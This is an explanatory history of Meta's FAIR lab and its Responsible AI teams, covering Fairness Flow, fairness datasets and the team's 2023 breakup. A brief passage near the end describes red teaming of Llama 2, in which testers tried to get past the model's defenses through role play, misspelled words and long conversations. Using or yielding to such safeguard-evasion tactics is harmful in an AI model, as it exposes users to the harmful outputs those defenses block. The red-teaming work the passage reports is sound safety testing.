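# Meta's FAIR lab and the company's Responsible AI and safety teams

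## How Facebook separated AI research from responsible AI, 2013 to 2021

FAIR is the fundamental AI research lab of Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021. The company founded the lab in 2013 as Facebook AI Research and later renamed it Fundamental AI Research. Its staff study general problems in fields such as computer vision and language, and they publish much of what they find. The company mostly did not ask them to study the harms of its own AI. From 2018 it gave that task to a separate team, which took the name Responsible AI in 2020 and worked mainly on fairness. Other teams worked on "integrity", Facebook's umbrella term for misinformation, hate speech, polarization and other abuse of its platforms.

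Changes to what people see on Facebook require a decision by those who run the News Feed, advertising or moderation. Much of this history depends on how far the research and responsibility teams could influence them.

### A research lab, a product team and a late addition

The fullest public account of the early years is Karen Hao's *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), an investigation for MIT Technology Review. Hao interviewed Facebook executives as well as current and former employees, many of whom spoke anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation.

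According to Hao, Facebook's leaders decided around 2013 to invest heavily in AI and created FAIR to advance the state of the art and Applied Machine Learning (AML) to build the results into Facebook's products. In December 2013 the company recruited Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, to lead FAIR. Three months later it put Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in charge of AML. Quiñonero had come from Microsoft in 2012 and had become known at Facebook for models that predicted which ads users would click. At AML he built FBLearner Flow, a platform on which engineers with little AI experience could train and launch a model within days. By mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers used it, and they had trained over a million models.

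The third team grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, then asked Quiñonero to start a group to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. It began work in April 2018 as the Society and AI Lab (SAIL), and in 2020 it merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI. Quiñonero came from the product side of the company, not from FAIR, and had spent six years making Facebook's recommendation systems better at holding people's attention.

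### What SAIL hoped to do and what it got

SAIL had five members at first, drawn from different parts of the company. One of them, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of a tool for measuring bias in AI models. The group also discussed bolder ideas, such as detecting comments that expressed extreme views and hiding them until a reader clicked to see them. Its members expected to begin by writing guidelines for product teams. They hoped that SAIL would later become a central office that evaluated AI projects and stopped those that broke the guidelines.

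The team did not gain that power. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow, and that many of the team's ideas stayed academic. In late August 2018, President Donald Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook, Google and Twitter of bias against conservatives. On September 20, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since SAIL's founding and asked what he had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from the models that moderate content. Bias became the team's top priority, and more money and staff followed. Rachad Alao, who joined in 2019 as the team's engineering director, told Hao that leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding this work.

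Hao concludes that the bias work served growth by answering the conservative critics and preparing Facebook for laws against algorithmic discrimination, which Schroepfer expected Congress to pass. Facebook denied both motives. A spokesperson said the company had set up the team because that was "the right thing to do", and *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Facebook denied focusing on bias for political reasons.

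Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias* reported in May 2018 that Kloumann had just presented the tool, by then called Fairness Flow, at Facebook's developer conference. The company had first tried it on its job recommendation algorithm, comparing results for men and women and for people over and under 40. So the bias work was more than four months old when Zuckerberg called his meeting, and it had started with employment discrimination, which had little to do with the dispute over conservative posts. But the dates do not contradict Hao's narrower point that, of all the work SAIL had considered, this was what the leadership chose to expand. The leadership's reasons remain disputed, and Facebook did not let Hao interview Zuckerberg.

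### The missing mandate over ranking

Hao's more serious charge is that the team did not work on the harm done by Facebook's ranking models, which choose the posts, groups and pages each user sees. Teams tested every new model on a small share of users and, according to Krishna Gade, a former News Feed engineering manager, discarded it if it reduced likes, comments and shares too much. An internal presentation from 2016 attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to Facebook's recommendation tools. A company task force formed in 2017 found that maximizing engagement was correlated with polarization. It proposed remedies, some of which it described as "antigrowth", but Facebook did not adopt most of them.

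Hao reports that neither SAIL nor Responsible AI ever had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. She went through a full list of Facebook's integrity projects, supplied by two spokespeople, and found that no other team had one either. A spokesperson replied that no single team does this work "because that's not how the company operates" and that the teams that know each part of the platform share it. Schroepfer, however, had earlier told Hao, when discussing Responsible AI, that the company creates a dedicated team when an area is important, urgent and poorly defined. A company may centralize one problem and distribute another, but neither statement explains why bias got a central team and the effects of ranking did not. Quiñonero said that ranking belonged to other teams and that his could not study everything.

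In a public note in November 2018, Zuckerberg acknowledged that posts attract more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules, and he proposed training models to detect these borderline posts and rank them lower in the feed. Hao objects that a detector learns from thousands of examples of a known kind of post, so it misses new falsehoods, which the ranking models keep promoting. LeCun said that Hao's article misdescribed how Facebook ranks content, what Quiñonero's role was and how his group worked. *Social Engagement vs. Social Good* relays LeCun's objection without details, so it is hard to assess.

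The company's later description matches Hao's account of the structure, if not the reasons for it. Facebook (2021), in *Facebook's five pillars of Responsible AI*, compared the Responsible AI team with a separate Privacy team and with Integrity teams that enforced the platform's policies. Enforcing a policy means acting on posts that break it or come close, which is a different job from deciding what the ranking models should reward.

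### Fairness Flow

Kloumann's prototype grew into Fairness Flow, Responsible AI's main tool. Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) describes it as a diagnostic software library. An engineer supplies a model's predictions, the correct answers, and each person's group, such as an age band or gender. The software then calculates the model's performance for each group and reports how confident one can be in any difference. It can reveal, for instance, that a model systematically overestimates some outcome for one group, but it cannot fix the difference or determine whether it is unfair.

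Fairness Flow's second function is to check the labels people give to training data. It compares their labels with those of experts and uses signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to distinguish between two explanations for their mistakes. Posts from one group may be harder to judge, or the labelers may be applying a stricter standard to those posts.

The guidelines that came with the tool listed four definitions of fairness for engineers to choose from. Hao illustrates two of them with speech recognition. One requires a system to be equally accurate for all accents, while the other requires only a minimum accuracy for each. A recognizer that is right 95% of the time for one accent and 88% for another would meet a minimum of 85% but fail a test of equality. Quiñonero drew the same distinction in an interview on the machine-learning podcast Gradient Dissent, *Joaquin Candela —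 Definitions of Fairness*. He also described equity, under which a group may deserve extra protection because of past disadvantage. He thought that engineers should raise such questions and leave the answers to policy experts, local staff and outsiders.

His main example was India's general election of 2019. Facebook could not hire enough people to review every post for election interference, so it used a model to pick out posts about civic matters and send those to reviewers first. If the model scored such posts too low in one language, speakers of that language would get less protection. Facebook had no data on caste or religion, which Quiñonero thought risky for a company to hold, so the team compared languages and regions. It wanted a given score to mean the same thing in all of them, so that about 60% of posts scored at 0.6 would need review. This work is a modest exception to Hao's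 verdict that Responsible AI's work was "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation, because it helped decide which posts people reviewed, though it did not change what the feed promoted.

In 2020 the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examined Fairness Flow as part of an audit of Facebook. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* found that use of the tool was voluntary, that some teams had no access to it, and that Facebook had applied it only a limited number of times. The auditors wanted such checks to be mandatory across the company. They declined to judge whether the tool worked, partly because they had not had full access to the details. In March 2021 Hao reported that none of the teams working directly on the News Feed, advertising or other products had to test for fairness, and that pay still depended on engagement and growth. Later that month Facebook confirmed that use of Fairness Flow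 was "currently optional" and said that it aimed to require comprehensive assessments over time. By June, according to Facebook, product teams within its AI organization were beginning to include fairness goals in their plans.

### Equal standards or equal impact

Hao describes a dispute in which the choice of definition decided whether a misinformation detector could work at all. In an illustrative case with invented numbers, two groups of users each post 1,000 items. The first group's posts include 100 items of misinformation, and the second group's include 50. A perfect detector flags exactly those 150 items, twice as many from the first group as from the second. A rule of equal impact would instead require the detector to flag the same number from each group.

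| Illustrative rule | Flagged, first group | Flagged, second group | False items missed | True items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector, no further rule | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal impact, at the lower number | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Equal impact, halfway | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Equal impact, at the higher number | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Equal impact causes at least 50 errors, whatever number is chosen. A better detector cannot reduce that minimum because the detector was already perfect.

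Responsible AI's guidance rejected the idea that a fair model must affect political groups equally. According to Hao, a case study in the documentation for Fairness Flow said that if conservatives post a greater share of misinformation, as judged by public consensus, the model should flag a greater share of conservative content. The same rule applied to liberals. Members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global policy, held instead that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that these members had once blocked a detector of medical misinformation because of such a difference, after it had noticeably cut the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The researcher said that removing the difference would have left the detector with no effect on the problem.

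A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of this kind and said the cases several newspapers had reported were individual instances that the press had mischaracterized. He would not comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models, so the account of the vaccine detector comes from one unnamed researcher. Responsible AI wrote its guidance after the policy team had begun its reviews, and many of the incidents came before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. MIT Technology Review corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan himself had used the tool, but stood by its statement that members of his team had demanded changes that contradicted the guidelines.

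Members of Responsible AI explained their view of the principle in a paper published the same month, *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021). The paper rejects removing an equal fraction of posts from every group as unworkable in real moderation. It instead bases removal on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that leaving up one harmful post is *c* times as bad as wrongly removing one harmless post. If a post has probability *p* of being harmful, removing it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and leaving it up has an expected loss of *c* × *p*. Removal is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 4, the threshold is 20%. The threshold doesn't depend on the share of harmful posts in a group, so every group should face the same one as long as mistakes are equally bad whoever they affect.

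Bakalar and colleagues also decline to equalize error rates by default. A perfect detector would have equal error rates because it makes no errors, but equalizing them for an imperfect detector would usually mean treating the group that posts more abuse more leniently. Bad actors could also manipulate the system by flooding the platform with crude harassment that is easy to catch. This would lower their group's rate of missed posts and force the system to let more subtle harassment through. They accept different thresholds where an error does more harm to one group, provided that somebody decides this openly, as a matter of policy.

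The example above assumes that everyone agrees which items are false. If the labelers were biased against one group, a gap in flagged posts might reflect their prejudice, and requiring equal impact would be a crude way to guard against it. Checking labels against expert judgment is a better way, though the experts may be biased too, as Facebook conceded. In VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*, the researcher Os Keyes asked who these experts were and why labelers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo should all use one version of the truth.

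### FAIR's route: the Hateful Memes challenge

FAIR's researchers instead approached the same platforms through public datasets and competitions. A well-documented case is *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020). Douwe Kiela was a research scientist at FAIR, but the paper lists all seven authors under Facebook AI, a broader name for the company's AI groups, so it does not show how much of the work was FAIR's alone.

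The challenge was to decide whether a meme, a picture with a caption, is hate speech. Often neither the picture nor the caption alone is enough to tell. The paper's mild example is the caption "love the way you smell today", which is friendly over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk. The researchers started with more than a million images from public American social media groups. Trained annotators rebuilt suitable memes with licensed stock photographs and rated them for hatefulness. For hateful memes, they then looked for "benign confounders", minimal changes to the picture or caption that made the meme harmless. A model that uses only the words or only the picture will do poorly on these pairs. The finished set held 10,000 memes, each of which took an average of 27 minutes of annotators' time.

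People classified 84.7% of memes correctly on a test set in which half were hateful, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, which was trained on images and captions together, scored 69.5%. A model given only the text scored 62.8%, and models given only the image did barely better than chance. The best model's score had been 64.7% when the challenge opened, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook is using more AI to detect hate speech* (2020). These results are for 2020 systems and don't show how well AI can classify memes today.

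Facebook offered $100,000 in prizes, and more than 3,000 people took part, according to DrivenData, which ran the competition. Within months, outsiders had narrowed the gap between models and people but had not closed it. DrivenData's *Hateful Memes* reports that the winners were 70–75% accurate on a new set of memes, compared with less than 65% for the best of the original models. In *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, Velioglu and Rose (2020) report a slightly higher 76.5% for their third-place entry.

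It is much less clear whether any of this changed moderation on Facebook. The definition of hate speech in the challenge resembled the company's own rules, and Kiela and colleagues pointed out that firms like Facebook must classify huge numbers of posts that combine text and images. The company said that AI had flagged about 95% of the hate speech it removed between July and September 2020, but that figure covers every kind of hate speech and leaves out whatever Facebook never found. Facebook's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* explains that prizewinners had to release their code and write up their methods, so Facebook's moderation engineers could adopt them like anyone else. The company's June 2021 survey of its responsible AI work mentions the challenge alongside Casual Conversations, a set of videos for testing fairness, but neither the survey nor the paper reports that the engineers used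 the winners' code or methods.

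## The Casual Conversations datasets and what they measured

Casual Conversations is a collection of short videos of people answering everyday questions. Facebook released it in April 2021 to help researchers test whether vision and audio models work equally well for different groups. Fairness Flow could make such comparisons only when an engineer already knew which group each person belonged to. The new dataset included labels for each person's age, gender and apparent skin tone.

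The method is subgroup evaluation, which measures a model's performance separately for each group instead of only on average. For example, if a model is right about 950 of 1,000 people in one group (95%) and 160 of 200 in another (80%), its overall accuracy is 92.5%, which hides the gap between the groups. Because the larger group dominates the average, overall accuracy would still be 87.5% if the model were right about only 100 of the 200 people in the smaller group. Each group must also be large enough to measure reliably. With 200 people, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and with 20 people it would be about 18.

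### How Facebook built the first dataset

The recordings came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition for software that detects videos in which AI has altered a person's face. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) describes it as a joint effort of industry, academia and civil society, announced in September 2019. *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (2021) reports a prize fund of $1 million and 2,265 participating teams. Facebook had filmed people for the competition and made deepfakes from some of the footage. For Casual Conversations, it added labels to the original recordings.

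*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset as 45,186 videos of 3,011 adults in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond, with about fifteen one-minute videos per person. Facebook paid the participants, who agreed to the use of their likenesses. Many older face datasets instead consist of pictures taken from the internet. Meta AI's *Casual Conversations Dataset* (2021) also gives an address where participants can ask to have their videos removed. But paid volunteers from five American cities are not a random sample of Facebook users. They also answered questions from an approved list on camera, so a model that does well on these videos may do worse on videos people film for themselves.

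Participants stated their own age and gender, so annotators didn't have to guess them. The gender options were male, female and other, which Facebook AI's *Shedding light on fairness in AI with a new data set* (2021) called insufficient. Only 0.1% of participants, about three people, chose "other", which is too few to measure how well any model works for them.

Eight annotators judged each participant's skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how skin reacts to sunlight. Type I is pale skin that always burns and never tans, and type VI is very dark skin that always tans and never burns. An uncertain vote counted half, and the type with the most votes became the label. Hazirbas and colleagues preferred skin tone to ethnicity because annotators can easily misjudge ethnicity from a face and visible traits matter most for a vision model. The scale is biased, though, because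 it gives three types to white skin, two to brown and one to black, so it can hide differences among people with dark skin. Researchers often merge the types into three pairs, each making up about a third of the dataset.

Annotators also marked the videos shot in low light, so researchers can check whether a model fails on dark skin in general or on low-light footage.

### What the tests of detectors and face classifiers found

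The first test used 4,945 videos that were also in the competition's private test set. Hazirbas and colleagues compared the five winning detectors by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model gives probability *p* to the correct answer, its loss on that video is −ln *p*, or about 0.11 when *p* is 90% and 2.3 when *p* is 10%. The table shows each detector's average loss, where lower is better.

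| Detector, in order of finish | Overall | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.195 | 0.147 | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.265 |
| WM | 0.176 | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
| NTechLab | 0.166 | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.209 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.209 |
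| The Medics | 0.213 | 0.164 | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

All five detectors did worse on skin type VI than on type I, and the competition's winner had the largest gap. But losses did not rise steadily as skin got darker. Most detectors did unusually well on type IV, and The Medics did worst on type III. The pattern was more consistent for precision, the share of flagged videos that are fake. On a weighted version of that measure, every detector got its two worst scores on types V and VI.

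Low precision means that a detector often calls real videos fake. Facebook AI's launch post instead described the problem as difficulty identifying fake videos of people with darker skin. Hazirbas and colleagues break down error counts by group only for real videos. Seferbekov's model wrongly flagged 246 of these, and 48% of those showed people with skin type V or VI. The share was between 42% and 50% for the other four detectors, although people with these skin types make up only about a third of the dataset. This comparison is rough because the one-third figure covers the whole dataset, not just the real videos in the test. Still, it suggests that a detector could discredit genuine footage of dark-skinned people, a harm the launch post did not mention.

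Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the rest of the competition's data may have been less balanced, and note that the teams never received the group labels. Third-placed NTechLab had the most even results across age, gender and lighting.

A second test covered three existing models that guess age and gender from a face. The most accurate, LightFace, had a precision on gender of 62.4% for skin type II and 41.7% for type VI, and the other two models showed similar drops. Hazirbas and colleagues see an obvious bias toward lighter skin. However, much of the gap may come from how they averaged the scores. LightFace's overall precision on gender was 44.1%, which is below its scores for all three age groups (44.3%, 45.4% and 59.9%). Those groups are of similar size, so pooling them should give about 50%.

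A likely explanation is that precision was calculated for each gender category and then averaged. A classifier that outputs only "male" or "female" scores zero on "other". If its precision were 63% for both men and women, its average would be 63% in a group with nobody labelled "other" and 42% in a group with even one such person. LightFace's actual scores were 61–62% for skin types II to IV and about 42% for types V and VI. The paper does not state its averaging rule, so the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. On age, LightFace did worst on type I, while the other two models did worst on type VI by a few points.

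### Speech recognition

In December 2021 the company added written transcripts to the dataset, which made it possible to test speech recognition. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*, used them to test four models. They removed the interviewers' speech, which left 573 of the 846 hours, and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person spoke.

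| Training data | Women | Men | Type I | Type III | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 31.8% | 37.1% | 27.5% | 34.6% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| 14,000 hours of transcribed social media video | 11.9% | 16.3% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 14.8% |
| The same plus about 2 million untranscribed hours | 8.5% | 11.3% | 7.8% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| As above, with a much larger model | 7.5% | 9.9% | 6.9% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% |

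Liu and colleagues used the bootstrap to find out which gaps could be due to chance. They drew people at random from each group, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the ratio between the two groups' error rates. They did this 1,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of results. They counted a gap as significant if that range excluded a ratio of 1. All four models made significantly more errors on men than on women, while age made little difference. Gaps between skin types were most often significant for the audiobook model.

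Meta AI's *A new resource to help measure fairness in AI speech recognition systems* (2022) reported that the systems did worse for speakers with relatively darker skin. This holds when comparing type I with all the other types combined, but the two best models made the most errors on type III. Type I also had only 22 hours of speech. Skin tone cannot affect sound directly, so Liu and colleagues treat it as a possible stand-in for something else, such as accent. They could not test this because the dataset has no information on accent or first language. Meta AI's *Speech fairness dataset* describes voice commands that Meta later collected from people who also gave their ethnicity and said whether they considered themselves native English speakers.

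Liu and colleagues then tried to close the gaps by training two of the video models further on 248 hours of Casual Conversations. The smaller video model's error rate fell from 9.8% to 6.8% for women and from 14.2% to 9.6% for men. The gap shrank from 4.4 to 2.8 percentage points, but the relative difference hardly changed. Men's error rate was 45% higher than women's before the extra training and 41% higher after. None of the four models was in use in Meta's products.

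### Version 2 and the choice of categories

Meta designed the second version with researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *Casual Conversations v2* (Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed how governments, surveys and earlier datasets divide people into groups, and used the review to draw up ten categories. Meta later counted eleven, by separating physical attributes from adornments such as tattoos and glasses. Participants would supply their age, gender, language, location, disabilities, physical attributes and adornments. Annotators would label skin tone, voice pitch, activity and the recording setup.

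The review led Meta to offer five named gender identities, a free-text box and an option not to answer. Meta kept the Fitzpatrick skin-tone scale so that researchers could compare results with older work, and added the Monk scale, whose ten tones cover light and dark skin more evenly.

The design left out facial expressions because people in different cultures show emotions differently and a model could infer things that a person did not mean to reveal. It also left out race and ethnicity because, Hazirbas and colleagues argued, countries define these differently and visible or audible traits better explain a model's errors. These are good reasons if the aim is to fix a camera or a speech recognizer, but the dataset can't show directly whether a product works worse for, say, Black Americans as a group. The first paper had acknowledged that tests using self-identified social categories might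 also be relevant.

*The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos that Meta collected of 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Participants answered one of five set questions or read a passage from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, translated into the language they were speaking. Annotators judged pitch from the audio alone, so that a speaker's appearance would not influence them.

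The wider coverage came with some imbalance. Most participants were under 40. The median age was 25 in India and 34 in the United States, and cisgender men far outnumbered cisgender women in India. A raw difference between the two countries could therefore partly reflect age or gender, so researchers need to compare participants of similar age and the same gender. No participants came from Africa or Europe.

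Porgali and colleagues did not test any models on the new videos, but others have since done so. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) used both versions of the dataset to test models that accept text, images and sound. The tasks included recognizing speech, languages and activities, whereas Facebook first tried the datasets on deepfake detectors.

### What the license permits and what Meta required

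Anyone who accepts the license can use the datasets to evaluate a model. The first version's license forbids training a model on the labels, so they can't be used to build a system that guesses gender or skin tone. Version 2's license allows training on some labels, but not those for age, gender, disability, physical attributes or adornments.

The company did not require its own teams to use either version. When it released the first, Facebook AI made the videos available to every internal team and was "encouraging" them to include the dataset in their evaluations. Two years later, Meta AI's *Introducing Casual Conversations v2* (2023) reported that the company used the first version to assess vision, language and speech models, but did not name a product, give a result or describe any resulting change. Much as with Fairness Flow, a product team that found a gap could decide for itself whether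 to fix it.

### Who made the datasets

The biographies at the end of the first paper suggest that the datasets were not FAIR's work. They place four of the paper's six authors, including Caner Hazirbas, in the AI Red Team, a group that looked for weaknesses in the company's AI, and no biography mentions FAIR. Readers could easily take the datasets for FAIR's work because the papers give the researchers' affiliation as "Facebook AI" or "Meta AI", labels that covered several teams. The red team's parent group also had a name similar to FAIR's. Meta AI's staff profile *Joanna Bitton* places the first paper's second author in the "AI Red Team at Facebook AI Applied Research".

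Other evidence connects the work with Integrity. Meta's website lists the first paper under that heading. Stefan Hermanek, who co-wrote the design paper for version 2, was the red team's product manager and worked on making Facebook's integrity systems harder to fool, according to RSA Conference's *Stefan Hermanek*.

The Responsible AI team had a smaller part. Facebook AI wrote that the dataset's makers had "consulted" the team about reusing the deepfake recordings, and the speech researchers expected their findings to inform the team's work. Jacqueline Pan, who co-wrote the first paper, was a program manager who developed responsible AI practices across the company. Porgali and colleagues thank the Responsible AI and FAIR teams, among others, for their support with version 2. So FAIR helped with version 2 in some way, but there is no evidence that it led either version.

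### Fairness datasets by FAIR researchers

FACET, by contrast, carries FAIR's name. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) labelled about 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs by occupation or activity, such as nurse or skateboarder, and by traits such as skin tone and hair type. The photographs came from an existing collection, so the researchers could not ask the people in them for their age or gender. Instead, trained annotators from six countries recorded how each person appeared. FACET therefore lacks the self-reported labels of Casual Conversations, but it includes a much greater variety of scenes. FAIR took the dataset's age groups and several other attributes from the other team's design paper for Casual Conversations version 2.

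One test measured how often a standard detector found the people in a photograph. When the detector's box had to overlap only roughly with the correct one, it found 98.4% of people with the lightest skin tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest. When the boxes had to match more closely, it found 85.0% and 80.4%. The detector therefore usually noticed people with dark skin but located them less exactly. The gap also varied with hair type. Under the stricter standard, the detector found 87.8% of bald people with light skin and 77.5% of bald people with dark skin, but among people with straight hair it did slightly better on those with dark skin. Comparisons like these require labels for several traits of the same person.

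HolisticBias tests language models with about 460,000 prompts, such as one in which a speaker introduces herself as a Catholic grandmother. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, produced the prompts by combining 594 descriptions of people with nouns and sentence templates. The paper's byline gives only "Meta AI" as the affiliation, but at least two of its five authors have links to FAIR. Melissa Hall also co-wrote FACET, and an undated Underline biography, *Adina Williams*, places Williams in the lab.

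A detector or speech recognizer can be right or wrong, but a conversation often has no single correct reply. Smith and colleagues define bias as any difference in a model's output that depends on the group mentioned, and leave it to others to decide which differences are harmful. In one test, they sorted chatbots' replies into 217 styles and measured how much the mix of styles changed depending on the group mentioned. BlenderBot 2.0, Meta's chatbot, sometimes responded with pity to people who mentioned a disability, which gave the paper its title.

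They then retrained the chatbot to respond more evenly. The measured bias of its larger version fell by 24%, mostly because expressions of sympathy, curiosity and confusion varied less. But envious and hateful styles varied more, and the chatbot repeated the prompt more often. Smith and colleagues concluded that the technique needed more research before wide use. The HolisticBias prompts have outlasted the technique, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, calls HolisticBias "a foundational resource" for testing the fairness of language systems.

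## The breakup of the Responsible AI team in November 2023

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, more than five years after Quiñonero had started it under the name SAIL. Most of the staff joined GenAI, the product organization Meta had formed that February to build generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video). Meta had already moved the team once, separating it from FAIR, and laid off some of its members.

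### Separate homes for FAIR and Responsible AI

Until June 2022, a single division called Meta AI managed both teams. Its head, Jerome Pesenti, planned the reorganization that dissolved it and then left the company. Meta (2022) announced the plan in a post by Andrew Bosworth, who had replaced Schroepfer as chief technology officer. Bosworth wrote that a central AI organization had helped in some areas but had made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products. Meta would therefore move its AI systems to the product groups, provided that they invested in advancing the technology as well as maintaining it.

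| Part of Meta AI | Its work | New home |
|---|---|---|
| FAIR | Fundamental research | Reality Labs Research |
| Responsible AI | Fairness and related questions | Social Impact |
| AI for Product | Recommendations, ads, commerce and the protection of users | Product engineering |
| AI4AR | Augmented reality | The extended-reality team in Reality Labs |

Bosworth's reason fits AI for Product well, since its engineers joined the people who ran the products, but it fits Responsible AI poorly. That team went to Social Impact. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, another news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes Social Impact as a group that makes tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platform. The engineers who built the recommendation and advertising models went elsewhere. If Meta wanted its fairness specialists to work closely with the teams whose models they tested, this was a strange place to put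 them, and Bosworth did not explain the choice.

FAIR kept its mission and its leaders, Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and Yann LeCun. FAIR's new parent organization was part of Reality Labs, Meta's division for virtual and augmented reality. Bosworth also asked Pineau to lead a new group of AI leaders from across Meta, which would evaluate the whole company's progress in AI. His description of the group did not mention harms.

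The post also supports Hao's account of where Responsible AI came from. Bosworth listed it among the initiatives that Meta's applied AI teams had "incubated", and mentioned FAIR only as an inspiration for those teams.

### The end of Responsible Innovation

In September 2022 Meta closed a separate group called Responsible Innovation. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022), a Fortune article that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The two groups are easy to confuse because they had similar names and both began in 2018. But Responsible Innovation looked for possible harms to society in anything the company was building, whether or not it used AI, and consulted privacy specialists, academics and users about new products and updates.

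Margaret Stewart, the vice president who founded the group, had published a post a year earlier explaining why she was optimistic about its work. Meta told the Journal that it remained committed to the group's aims and would give most of the staff other roles, though it did not guarantee everyone a job. The company was cutting costs. In July it had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January. The timing suggests cost-cutting played a part, but it does not explain why Meta chose this group.

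### Cuts and a turn toward compliance

The Responsible AI team survived that round, but Meta laid off some of the team's members in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, which does not give a number.

In October of that year, Business Insider described the team as having little autonomy and said its work had turned toward legal compliance. The lack of autonomy is consistent with the use of Fairness Flow being voluntary. The turn toward compliance may be partly a response to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which, as Hao recounts, had accused Facebook of inferring traits such as race from users' data and using them to choose which housing ads to show. The accusation came only months after Zuckerberg had made bias the team's priority. At the time, Facebook was running thousands of models and had tested almost none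 for bias.

A turn toward compliance could have given the team more influence over the problems that the law covers, because a product manager can ignore a colleague's advice more easily than a legal requirement. But compliance work leaves less time for harms that no law addresses yet, which SAIL's founders had hoped to study.

### The statement to the UK summit

Weeks before the breakup, Meta presented the team to governments as evidence of its commitment to safety. The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers, on November 1 and 2, 2023. In its written statement for the summit, Meta (2023) said "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" to support work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, dates the statement October 20. This is consistent with its contents, since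 Meta mentions products it had announced in October and refers to the summit as still to come.

In the same passage, Meta credits FAIR with spending a decade "working to develop safer AI systems". That description is generous, because the lab's main task was to advance the field. Some FAIR researchers had worked on hate speech and bias, on projects such as the Hateful Memes challenge and FACET, but Meta cites no FAIR project to support the claim.

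Its most detailed evidence concerns Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in July 2023 for others to download and adapt. Employees, contractors and outside firms had tried to provoke harmful answers from it, a practice known as red teaming. They asked about subjects such as criminal planning, human trafficking and medical treatment, and tried to get around the model's defenses with role play, misspelled words and long conversations. Meta also tested whether its models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings "marginal". In August it submitted Llama 2 to a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people tested models from several companies.

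Meta wrote that it had built on the "strong foundation" of FAIR and Responsible AI when preparing these releases. It did not say which tests, if any, Responsible AI had run or whether the team's findings had changed the model.

### November 18

On Saturday, November 18, the technology news site The Information, citing an internal post, reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team. Reuters relayed the news before Meta had commented, adding that the company was moving resources into generative AI. Most members would join GenAI, and the rest would join AI infrastructure, which Verdict describes as the division responsible for the systems and tools Meta uses to develop and run AI products.

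According to PYMNTS's *Meta Reassigns Responsible AI Team to New Duties*, which relays a later Reuters report, Meta said it wanted to bring the staff closer to core product development. They would keep working to prevent harm from AI, and those in GenAI would continue to support responsible AI efforts across the company. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the changes would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs", according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*.

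These articles rely on the same internal post and company statement, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation. They leave out how many people moved, whether any objected and who would supervise them. But they agree on where people moved, and none describes a transfer to FAIR.

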